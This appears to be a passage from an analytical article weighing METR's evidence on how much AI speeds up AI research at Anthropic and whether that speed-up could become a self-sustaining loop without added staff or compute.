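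METR's findings weaken some of these explanations. A fluke is less likely now that later models have continued the faster trend, and METR ruled out faster growth in compute. But Anthropic may have been catching up after an unusually slow period before late 2025, which METR lists as a reason its figure could be too high. If so, progress might return to something closer to the industry's usual rate.

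The choice of scale also matters. On a chart Naam made by converting AECI scores to Epoch AI's index, Mythos was roughly on the trend that began in 2024. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that the two charts used the same underlying scores. The same results can look like an acceleration at Anthropic and a continuation of the industry's trend, and both can be true if Anthropic began below that trend and then caught up.

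Naam's estimate that the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself doesn't depend on that chart. METR's assessment doesn't refute the estimate either, because a laboratory can work at twice its old pace even when the feedback is much too weak to keep the pace rising.

The shortfall is smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' work, where research productivity rises 9% per point on Epoch's index but would need to rise 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The difference compounds, though, so after 10 more points productivity would be 2.4 times as high at 9% per point, compared with about 4 times as high at 15%.

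METR's trial gives good reason to distrust the engineers' reports behind the 9%. But the estimate depends on how the reports change, so it is too high only if engineers exaggerate more as the models improve. If they always report twice the true figure, a rise from 1.5x to 3x is reported as a rise from 3x to 6x, which is the same growth. The jump from 6x to 12x in Anthropic's polls within a few months could partly reflect increasing exaggeration.

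METR saw no strong diminishing returns, and no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the sceptics, but it is compatible with Garicano and Imas's conclusion about ideas getting harder to find, if AI has so far added research effort faster than the difficulty has grown. METR's assessors changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more information and said they weren't confident in their finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

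### From a speed-up to a self-sustaining loop

People who cite these measurements may be claiming that AI speeds up AI research, that the speed-up is growing, or that AI would keep improving AI without added human labour or compute.

AI very probably speeds up research at Anthropic. The index, the interviews, the amount of code and the judgement of outsiders who hadn't expected much acceleration all suggest this. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Given METR's evidence, neither 1.15x nor more than 2x would be surprising.

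The evidence that this speed-up is growing is weaker, partly because METR used the index to compare just one rate before October 2025 with one rate afterwards. If scores rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, the pace increased once, but the comparison can't show whether it is still increasing. An analyst would need rates from several successive periods, much as Fermi's team needed several neutron counts.

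AI's contribution could still have grown while the total pace stayed the same. METR thinks that other causes were important in late 2025 and that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. If AI's share of the 0.9 gain was 40% at first and is now 80%, for example, AI's own speed-up would have risen from about 1.4x to 1.7x within a year, even though overall progress was 1.9 times the old rate throughout. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months. This makes it more likely than not that AI's speed-up grew during 2026, but much of the support for that conclusion is METR's judgement of evidence that nobody else can see.

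None of these data show that the loop would continue without more people or chips. Anthropic kept adding both throughout the period. METR ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic's ordinary compute growth still contributed to its progress, and hiring may have contributed to the acceleration.

AI's speed-up multiplies the pace that people and chips would achieve without it. If Anthropic froze its staff and computing power, and this cut the underlying pace to a quarter of its 2024–2025 level, AI's 1.7x speed-up would bring progress to about 43% of that level. Restoring the 2024–2025 pace would require a 4x speed-up. Starting an explosion would require a larger speed-up, with each gain arriving sooner than the last.
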